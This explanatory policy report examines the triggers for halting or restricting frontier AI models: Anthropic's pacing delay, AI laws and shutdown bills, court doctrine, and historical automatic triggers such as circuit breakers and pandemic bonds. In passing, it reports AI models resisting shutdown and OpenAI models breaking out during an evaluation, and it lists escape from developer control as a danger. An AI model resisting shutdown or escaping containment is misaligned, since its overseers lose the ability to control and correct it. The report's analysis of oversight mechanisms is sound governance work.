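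The appendix also uses a definition that does not fit the November determination well. It covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed the AI-research threshold, and Anthropic had not concluded this about any released model. The duty to delay when Anthropic is ahead extends to a model that it will "imminently develop", so it might have covered the next one. But the minimum duty to obtain an outside review depends on a Risk Report covering a highly capable model. Anthropic could therefore declare the threshold met based on its overall pace without clearly triggering the duties that depend on a particular model.

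Anthropic did more than this minimum. It gave METR a private version of the August report before declaring the threshold met, and the policy states that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in situations that the appendix doesn't cover.

The policy may also have influenced what Anthropic chose to work on. The delay was meant to improve weight security and alignment, and the policy's industry-wide recommendations for this threshold cover both. But Amodei presented the delay as the company's own decision.

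### Costly restraint or a small concession?

Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, stressed that Anthropic had done more than delay a model. He listed several sacrifices, including moving researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei made a broader case for acting alone, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and claims those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. On this view, even a short delay can do good beyond Anthropic if competitors feel pressure to match it.

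Mowshowitz (2026), who had criticized Anthropic's February rewrite, accepted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts itself by doing so. But he argued that by staying at the front, Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices. He believes even the best of those practices are inadequate, in which case the harm outweighs the benefit. He also noted that Amodei concedes the strategy can work, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead.

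Others had publicly opposed Anthropic before the announcement. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, though they may have been reacting to other news or have valued the extra security. In the earlier example, a company broke its promise because pausing would have hurt it more than the damage to its reputation did. Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have put it under that kind of pressure, so the case doesn't test whether it would accept a pause that did.

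The delay is also short compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks and worked at double the old pace for the other 46 weeks of the year, it would still progress about 1.8 times as fast as before. To return to the old rate, it would have to stop for half the year. The actual delay did not stop all progress, because it applied to pretraining one model and researchers could keep using existing ones. Lifland and colleagues all expect that in 2027 AI will become good enough for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially.

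The delay can still be worthwhile despite these figures, because its purpose was to improve protections, not to restore the old pace. Six weeks could be very valuable if that was all the security team needed. But the policy sets no standard that Anthropic must meet before pretraining can begin, so in January the company will decide for itself whether it has done enough.

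## Triggers in AI law and in proposed law

American law doesn't set the standard that Anthropic's policy leaves out. State AI laws mostly require developers to publish their own contingency rules. The EU goes further by imposing duties on the developer of any general-purpose model above a threshold, and it can order a developer to restrict or recall a dangerous model. Members of Congress have proposed similar powers, but none of their bills has become law.

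| Law | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes large developers publish and follow their own frameworks | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same, with annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Imposes duties above a threshold and lets the Commission restrict models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
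| EU Code of Practice | Offers developers a voluntary way to meet those duties | In use since August 2025 |

### Laws that make companies write their own rules

Most of SB 53's duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, how it tests models against them and how it reduces the risk. The developer chooses the thresholds and the required measures, but must then follow the framework. California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

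This makes a voluntary promise enforceable without making it stronger. A company can hardly break a promise only to "consider" a pause, so the law gives lawyers a reason to write vaguely. A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days after the change. Outsiders therefore get no chance to object before the change takes effect.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final RAISE Act dropped that ban and follows California's approach. The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

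*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares these laws with the EU's Code of Practice and the Seoul commitments. Nearly all of them require security measures, such as protecting model weights, and many require incident reports. New York requires a report within 72 hours, while California and the EU set deadlines based on the incident's severity.

The EU's Code requires more of a framework than SB 53 does. A developer that signs the Code must divide each major risk into tiers, decide beforehand which levels of risk are acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks meet that standard. It must also estimate when its models will reach the next tier. But signing is voluntary, and a developer may show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act.

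### Duties that begin above a threshold

The AI Act's rules for the largest general-purpose models work as an automatic trigger. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10^25 training operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

Officials can override the compute threshold. A developer may argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it because of its capabilities or number of users. An independent scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model.

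The Act also contains a rule that the Commission can choose whether to apply. If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. Where necessary and appropriate, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

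The Commission has had these enforcement powers only since 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how they work in practice. Restriction, withdrawal and recall apply to models on the EU market, so they would do little about a model that an American company used only for its own research. Such a model is the most likely to be the first to meet Anthropic's AI-research threshold.

### The shutdown of June 2026

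The United States has no comparable law, but a government order has already led a company to shut down frontier models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality at scale, so it had to cut off everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

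*America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), published in Small Wars Journal, summarises an article by Alan Rozenshtein. He argued that the order revealed the federal government's enormous power over frontier AI and its lack of a coherent legal framework for when to use it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, similarly argued that even if the danger justified the order, the government had been caught unprepared and had relied on legally questionable powers designed for other purposes, without giving Anthropic due process.

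The episode is probably the best argument for writing emergency powers in advance. An administration that had just rejected licensing still became alarmed and halted a model, so the absence of an AI law doesn't reliably protect developers. With a written power, a developer would know what the government has to show, how long an order can last and where to challenge it.

Others want such powers because they distrust the companies. ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation, published a September letter in which a coalition urged the Senate to let the government set binding safety standards. The coalition argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies choose to disclose. Representative Ted Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to his office's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*.

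### Three emergency powers compared

On 23 July 2026, House members introduced two bills with emergency powers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists one of them, the FRONTIER Act, as H.R. 9925. The other was the AI Kill Switch Act, which Lieu wrote with the Republican Nathaniel Moran. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October.

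| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | An incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | A federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Secretary of Homeland Security |
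| What officials must show | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A detailed case, which the judge assesses afresh | That a listed incident has happened |
| Review | A hearing, then the federal courts in Washington | The judge hears the case before any order | An appeal to the Secretary, with the order still in force |

The FRONTIER Act covers all five parts of a contingency rule. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the largest developers would have to retain a licensed outside evaluator. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

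A provisional order could last 45 days. The developer would usually get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent to wait. A final order would need a written finding and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding, so a developer could face 135 days of restrictions under the two orders before a renewal was needed. Every order would have to state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary would have to rescind it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. Penalties for defying an order could reach $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

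At the hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal body could restrict a model on these grounds, which would rule out another improvised shutdown like the one in June. If the Secretary did nothing, the rest of the federal government could not use a different law to deal with the same danger. The Kill Switch Act would need a specific exemption to work alongside this proposal.

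An order under the Kill Switch Act would have no fixed time limit and could not stop training. The bill's main advantage is that it would require developers to build and maintain the means to shut their systems down, and require officials to check that developers had carried out an order. The FRONTIER Act does not expressly require either.

The Kill Switch Act applies only after something has gone wrong, so it could not prevent a first catastrophe. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out that the bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Lieu and Moran cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason for the bill, but OpenAI's models broke out during an internal evaluation, so an identical event would apparently not meet the trigger.

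### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft sets nearly the same harm threshold as the FRONTIER Act but makes it much harder for the government to act. The danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The evaluators would again have 72 hours to report an imminent danger, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could stop anything.

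Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing an order.

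The draft directs the judge to consider *F*, the cost of a false alarm in the earlier formula for acting on uncertain evidence, but not *L*, the loss from a missed danger. Anthropic could reply that *L* is already in the trigger, because Commerce must prove a risk of at least the threshold size. But a danger that could kill 51 people and one that could kill a million would both meet the trigger, and the judge's list of things to weigh would then include only the cost of acting.

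The draft would also override some state laws on frontier AI and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks the draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. Hashim still prefers some parts of the draft to the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

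Requiring a judge's approval has advantages for a company that the government shut down without warning in June. A judge is less likely than a cabinet member to act on a political grudge, and the developer gets a hearing before it loses any money. But the hearing delays the order, so the safety buffer has to include the time it takes. The FRONTIER Act lets officials act first and explain later, which suits an emergency better as long as the first order lasts only a short time.

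Anthropic defended its draft as "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, conceded that the language on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it.

### What counts as imminent?

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warned that proposals for AI "kill switches" leave it unclear who could order a shutdown, how much the order would cover and what would justify it. This criticism applies less to the FRONTIER Act than to some other proposals, because the Act names the official who can issue an order and the activities it can stop. However, the Act's central term is hard to define precisely.

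The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of a large harm, and an imminent one as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Suppose a released model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but nobody is known to be trying. Read literally, the definition would let the Secretary act, because the risk is already present. But in ordinary speech a danger is imminent only if the harm is close, and the Secretary could not act on that reading because nobody could show that an attack was weeks away. Companies wrote most of their own thresholds for this same danger.

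The bill also doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Suppose a suspension would cost $2 billion if the model turned out to be safe, and a missed danger would cost $20 billion. By the formula, the government should act when the probability of danger is above 2/22, or about 9%. A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would refuse to act at probabilities between 9% and 50%, where the formula favors acting. That judge would leave on sale the model from the earlier example that had passed an easy biology test and had a 10.5% chance of being dangerous.

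The 50-casualty and $1 billion figures come from SB 53, which uses them to define the risks a company must write about. A company that wrongly leaves a risk out of a document can add it the next day. Far more depends on the definition when it is used to decide whether the government may close a business, a purpose for which it was not drafted.

Anthropic's determination in November shows another gap. AI that doubles the pace of AI research would not by itself meet the trigger for blocking a model in either the FRONTIER Act or Anthropic's draft, because it need not involve a weapon, a cyberattack or a model out of control. Faster research could still bring all of those dangers closer.

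Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, which advises corporate risk officers, makes the same complaint about newer proposals. California's "emergency" and a federal outline's "serious and immediate danger" are matters of judgement, and neither text states what evidence would meet its standard. The piece also calls a shutdown order a mere "paper control" if nobody has tested the procedure or found out what else would stop working. An opinion article in CyberScoop argued that the problem of unpredictable AI agents will be harder to fix than the Kill Switch Act implies. An order to a developer also couldn't recall copies of an open model that other people had already downloaded.

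Some vagueness in a trigger is hard to avoid. A legislature that listed every qualifying test result would repeat the mistake of fixing technical details too early, and officials could not act on a danger missing from the list. Congress could keep a broad trigger and add a short list of events that are enough to meet it, such as an evaluator's referral or a model's escape from a secured system. Officials could then act quickly on those events and would have to debate only whether other events meet the trigger.

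### Licences, caps and speed limits

By December 2026, the main proposals in Congress had moved beyond emergency orders. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

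The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. This reverses the default of a contingency rule, because the developer has to wait even if nobody has found a danger. A licensing body also doesn't need to prove that harm is imminent, which largely removes the dispute over the word "imminent". But every advanced model has to be reviewed, including the harmless ones.

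The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the bill's emergency power as "targeted" and the bill itself as a minimum that states can add to.

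None of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws, so a state could still write a better trigger if Congress wrote a bad one. By contrast, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden closely related state laws, as would a Senate draft that Stan (2026) described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

The SAFE AI Act is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the pace of development. It would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing and standards, require companies to state and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities or the inputs to development may grow. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

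A limit on the rate of growth depends on measurement even more than Anthropic's research threshold does. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely with the method, and a company near its limit would have reason to argue for the method that gave the lowest figure. Limits on inputs, such as computing power, would be easier to enforce but would miss progress from better algorithms.

The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. Officials could therefore halt a model long before they had standards for deciding when to do so. Over those 18 months, effective computing power would grow about 32-fold at the tenfold yearly rate implied by Bengio and colleagues' 2024 figures.

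California may act sooner. On 18 November, the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout development, emergency shutdown orders and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. The governor-elect promised to work on them with the legislature from January. State lawmakers introduced bills on 7 December for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and for emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). A moratorium needs no trigger to begin, but the legislature would have to decide what should end it. If it ended on a fixed date, it could end before anyone had established that self-improving AI was safe.

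Amodei has also gone beyond Anthropic's October draft. One of the five principles for legislation in his November essay is "speed limits" that would rule out full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The other four principles cover risk assessment, tests and audits, evaluators inside companies, and the general pace of frontier development.

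A wait of this kind has a much simpler trigger than an emergency order, since nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. The regulator only needs to know whether and when a company finished training a model that advances the frontier. A company could dispute whether its model advanced the frontier, or release many small improvements that individually didn't. Even so, these questions are easier to settle than whether a catastrophe is imminent. The drawback is that the wait delays safe models as long as dangerous ones.

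### Laws that depend on a future finding

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. A developer halted under one of these bills could argue that Congress had given that power to an official by letting them decide when the law applied. The Supreme Court first rejected such an argument in 1813, and in later cases it allowed officials more and more judgement.

In 1810, Britain and France were both interfering with American shipping. Congress provided that if one of them stopped and the President proclaimed it, an expired trade ban would revive against the other unless it also stopped within three months. President Madison proclaimed that France had complied, and the ban returned against Britain. The owner of cargo seized from the ship Aurora objected that a proclamation could not give a law its force. In *The Brig Aurora*, the Supreme Court saw no reason why Congress could not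 revive the ban conditionally.

The ban was constitutional, but the finding that triggered it was doubtful. Madison had relied on a letter from the French foreign minister, and France kept seizing American ships. A legally sound trigger is still unreliable if whoever applies it accepts weak evidence that its condition has been met.

*Field v. Clark* (1892) concerned a tariff law that let sugar, coffee and some other goods into the United States duty-free. The President had to suspend the exemption for any country whose duties on American products he considered "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". That takes more judgement than finding out whether a decree has been revoked. The Court nevertheless treated him as the "mere agent" of Congress, whose role was to declare that the condition Congress had set was met.

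In *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928), an importer challenged a higher duty on barium dioxide. Congress had told the President to adjust tariffs to equalise the costs of producing goods at home and abroad. The Court upheld the law, holding that Congress must give the official an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts still use this test.

The test is lenient. The Court has struck down laws on this ground in only two cases, both in 1935. One of them, *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, concerned a law that let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas but did not say when he should do so. A law that let the Secretary of Commerce halt "any AI model" without naming a condition would have the same defect.

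In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, six to three, a fund for telephone and internet services. The law told the Federal Communications Commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies, and the majority read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. It also held that Congress must give more guidance when it confers a broader power. Halting a major company's main product is a broad power. The three dissenters would have demanded stricter limits even for the fund.

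A court would therefore probably uphold a trigger such as "imminent catastrophic risk", since it specifies the kind of danger and how large it must be. The greater risk is that a court upholds the law but strikes down a particular order. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. If the Secretary halted a model because it could help with a biological weapon, but the judge decided that "imminent" required an attack to be close, the order would fail even if the evidence about the model was strong.

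The more ambiguous a trigger is, the more courts will have to decide what it means after the fact, when delay may be harmful. Judges also usually require an agency to explain how its evidence supports its conclusion. Anthropic protected Claude Opus 4 as a precaution because it could not rule out a risk, but that would be a weak explanation for a compulsory halt unless the law made uncertainty a sufficient reason.

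Criminal penalties raise a separate problem, because people must be able to tell what the law forbids. The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this problem by punishing violations of an order that lists specific restrictions. A law that directly made it a crime to run an "unacceptably dangerous" model would be much easier to challenge as vague.

### Rules that begin when compliance is cheap

LawAI has proposed an "automatability trigger", which is based on the cost of regulation instead of the size of the danger. A legislature would pass a duty now, but the duty would take effect only once AI could do most of the work of complying with it. An official would first have to find that a suitable AI system existed, was accurate enough and was available to companies for less than a stated price.

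Suppose a reporting duty would cost a small developer $2 million a year in staff time, and the legislature sets the duty to begin once that cost falls to $100,000. If AI halved the cost every year, the duty would begin after a little more than four years. If AI improved faster, the duty would begin sooner, without anyone having to predict the rate.

The idea fits the earlier formula for acting under uncertainty. When a law requires testing or reporting, the cost of a false alarm is mostly the cost of complying. If AI made compliance ten times cheaper, the 5% cut-off in the earlier example would fall to about 0.5%, so the law could reasonably cover many more models.

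An automatability trigger is much less useful for a pause or a limit on sales, because the company loses revenue and time and automating the paperwork doesn't reduce that loss. Even for the duties it suits, the trigger could come late, since a dangerous capability may appear before a cheap compliance tool does. Companies that would have to comply might be slow to build such a tool, although other firms could profit from selling one. And if the same kind of model did the research and checked the compliance, a regulator would need some other way to catch errors common to both.

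### Emergency planning in China

China could introduce thresholds through a system it already uses for other disasters. Under its emergency law, authorities grade warnings about natural disasters, industrial accidents and disease outbreaks in four colours, from blue to red, and prepare plans for each level. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Chinese authorities are extending the four phases of emergency management (prevention, warning, response and recovery) to advanced AI.

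The authorities were still developing concrete methods for prevention and warning. Zhang and colleagues suggest borrowing these from frontier safety frameworks. Developers would test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and crossing each threshold would trigger safeguards planned in advance, much as a higher flood warning level triggers a stronger response.

The proposal would link capability thresholds to officials who already have duties when a warning is raised, which most company frameworks do not do. It could also be easier to adopt than a new law because it fits established practice. But flood warnings are based on long records of water levels and past damage, and capability evaluations have no such record. A local official would also need to know whether an orange warning about an AI model called for action from a developer, a data centre or a hospital.

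### A conditional treaty

National rules can leave a developer at a disadvantage if foreign competitors keep going. A conditional AI safety treaty is meant to reduce that problem by having states agree on a halt before they need one. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a possible treaty that would require strict oversight of models above a compute threshold, including audits of the models and of their developers' security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

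The compute threshold determines which models need monitoring, and the institutes judge whether development must stop. States that disagree about the danger could still sign such a treaty, for the reasons Bengio and colleagues gave for automatic triggers. In the earlier game, one kind of developer would keep its rule if it were at least 60% sure that its rival would too, and a treaty might persuade it to do so. The treaty would need inspections that each side trusted, but a state might refuse them to protect military secrets.

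Choosing who judges the risks would be harder in an international agreement than in national law, because there is no court that a powerful state must obey. If every institute had to agree that the risks were unacceptable, the country with the leading developers could block a halt that would end its lead. A majority vote would remove that veto but give the country less reason to sign.

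## The historical record of rules that take effect automatically

The EU's compute threshold is too new to show how well an automatic trigger works in practice, but other fields have used such rules for much longer. Some of their triggers have worked within seconds, while others took months or never produced the planned measures.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

A market-wide circuit breaker halts share trading across a country when prices fall by a set percentage in one day. American exchanges adopted one in 1988, a year after the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day. The current version uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

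As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the S&P 500 fell by 7% on four days in less than two weeks. On 16 March, it fell that far within one second of the market opening. Each time, the exchanges halted trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of the halt. The index never reached the 13% threshold, although it came within a percentage point on 16 March.

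These figures come from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which concluded that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges, which wrote the report with advice from large trading firms, were judging their own rule. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* is also broadly favourable. It found that prices became more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged people to buy the stocks that had fallen most. But Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that there were no obvious signs that the market had stopped working properly, and that it would probably have been fine without the halts.

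The rule at least operated as written, partly because the exchanges had practised. The systems that distribute American share prices run circuit-breaker tests four times a year, and each exchange must join at least two. While preparing for a 2019 test, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening on the day after a 20% fall, and they agreed on a common procedure in March 2020. The weakest step was manual, because the futures exchange CME stopped trading only after its staff heard about each halt on a conference call. This took about a minute, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts during these delays across the four halts.

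The exchanges needed several attempts to find suitable thresholds. The original rule used a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was 12% of the index in 1988. As share prices rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage fall, much as a fixed compute threshold covers a growing number of ordinary models. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in 1997, but when the Dow reached it that October, it had fallen only 4.54%. It had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second threshold then closed the market early, and regulators concluded that both thresholds had been too low.

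In 1998, the stock exchanges switched to percentage thresholds for halting trading and set the lowest at 10%. In May 2010, the Dow dropped about 9% within minutes and recovered without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the thresholds. Each correction followed an event that exposed the error, but a rule designed for a single catastrophe might never be corrected this way.

### China's four-day rule and the magnet effect

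China introduced its own circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A 5% move in the CSI 300 index would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move would close the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day, and again on 7 January. The second time, it hit the 7% threshold about a minute after trading resumed, and the market closed less than half an hour after opening. The regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

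Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016) reports that the regulator's spokesman denied the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but said its "negative effect" had outweighed the positive. Shine's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* quotes a statement from the regulator blaming a "magnet effect", in which investors rush to sell as the index nears a threshold and so push it there faster.

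Such a rush can be rational. Suppose an investor needs cash by this evening and would normally sell a few shares every hour. If the market may close early, the investor has a reason to sell everything now. Other investors don't need cash but don't want to hold shares they can't sell while bad news arrives. Buyers face the same risk, so they will buy only at a lower price, which brings the halt closer.

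China's thresholds were especially likely to cause this. After a 5% fall, the index had to lose only another 2.1% of its remaining value to reach 7%, which would close the market for the day. An American index that has fallen by 7% has to lose another 6.5% to reach the next threshold, which brings only another 15-minute halt.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues tested the explanation in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, using second-by-second prices from Chinese index futures, which are contracts based on the future value of a share index. As the index approached a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely. Traders also wanted to trade more, but the supply of offers to trade with them did not grow. The researchers found no such pattern of jumps in a comparison period without circuit breakers, even though the index fell far enough to have triggered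 them. But they found no magnet effect in the general direction of prices or in ordinary volatility.

Other events that week complicate their case. They describe the period as free of major economic shocks, but the central bank was letting the currency weaken, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. Either could have made investors want to sell. Kim, Suardi and Zhao nevertheless found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts delayed the market's adjustment to new information and contributed to volatility.

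American evidence is also mixed. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears a halt, and found the same pattern in American futures between 2013 and 2020. This evidence is hard to interpret because markets approach a threshold only on bad days, when volatility is likely to be high anyway.

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. It pointed out that the S&P 500 fell by 6.07% on 11 March 2020 without reaching 7%, and that after each of the four halts the index fell further but did not reach 13%. However, three of the four halts came within six minutes of the market's opening, which left very little time to observe how traders behaved as the index approached 7%. The group's evidence against a magnet effect is therefore stronger for the 13% threshold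 than for the 7% one.

The magnet effect seems real but depends on the rule's design. It is probably strongest when people can see the trigger approaching, can act before it and expect the measures to hurt them. A developer expecting a ban on new releases would have a similar reason to release a model early.

### The World Bank's pandemic bonds

The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa showed how long governments could take to raise money for an outbreak. In response, the World Bank created the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which from 2017 included $425 million of insurance. Investors supplied $320 million of this by buying bonds. The bonds paid interest, but investors would lose some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions written into the contract. The rest came from similar contracts with insurers.

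Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, promised that when Ebola next appeared, money would go out "with the first case", according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). Under the prospectus, however, the insurance would make its first Ebola payment, of $45 million, only after 250 confirmed deaths, including at least 20 in a second country.

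An Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo killed 2,287 people between August 2018 and June 2020, according to WHO (2020). This was more than nine times the number of deaths required for a payout, but the insurance paid nothing because only a few people died in a second country, neighbouring Uganda. The second-country condition was meant to identify outbreaks that were becoming international, but it also made the insurance less likely to help fund health workers' efforts if they succeeded in keeping Ebola inside Congo.

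The facility did help through a separate fund, from which a committee could release cash. The fund provided $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the larger one in 2019. Money arrived within days of the committee's approval, so the part of the facility that relied on human judgement was more flexible and faster than the automatic part.

The conditions for Covid-19 again required 250 deaths in eligible countries and 20 in each of at least two of them. In addition, 12 weeks had to pass from the start of the outbreak, and cases had to be growing exponentially. The World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020) gives the dates:

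| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March 2020 | Start of the two-week period that satisfied the growth condition |
| 17 April | An independent company reports that every condition is met |
| 27 April | The facility allocates $195.84 million to 64 countries |
| 30 September | The last of the money has reached its recipients |

For the purposes of the bonds, the outbreak started on 31 December 2019, so the allocation came almost 17 weeks later and the full transfer after nine months. The sum was all $150 million of the riskier class of insurance and one-sixth of the $275 million in the other class, the most the contract allowed for a coronavirus.

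The World Bank notes that the world's poorest countries had only 0.62% of reported cases when the trigger was met. That makes the payment look early, but these countries likely missed many cases. The more serious problem is that money is most useful before an outbreak grows. The Center for Global Development cites WHO's estimates that an effective response to the 2014 Ebola epidemic would have cost $5 million in the first month, but $490 million four months later.

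Tacheva, Brown and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The devil's in the detail* that the bonds failed to provide the rapid funding they were created for. They also cite an argument that poor countries should have received money before their first cases, when it could still have kept the virus out. The facility's rules prohibited such early payments.

Much of the problem came from the need to attract investors. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist quoted by Good Authority, argues that making the bonds attractive meant making a payout less likely. "It was a good deal for investors, not for global health," she said. Poor countries did receive more than the $107.2 million that donors had paid in premiums, but the Center for Global Development compares this to winning the lottery, which doesn't make the ticket a good purchase. It thinks the Bank could easily have borrowed the money itself.

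The Center still defends insurance with automatic triggers. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, a Caribbean insurance fund announced within hours that it would pay, because its trigger was essentially the earthquake's magnitude. Instruments measure an earthquake as it happens, whereas a pandemic's death count depends on clinics, laboratories and governments that may be overwhelmed or unwilling to report. The World Bank did not renew its pandemic insurance when it expired in July 2020.

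### Automatic budget cuts

Congress tried to make itself reduce the federal deficit with a 1985 law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings. The law set annual limits that would bring the deficit to zero by 1991. If forecasts showed a deficit well above the limit, the government would have to make across-the-board cuts, half from defence and half from other programmes. Some programmes, including Social Security, were exempt.

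Two budget offices would forecast the deficit. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, would review the forecasts and calculate the cuts, and the President would have to order them without changes. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled seven to two that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Calculating the cuts meant interpreting and carrying out a law, which is an executive task, and Congress could not give that task to an official it could remove.

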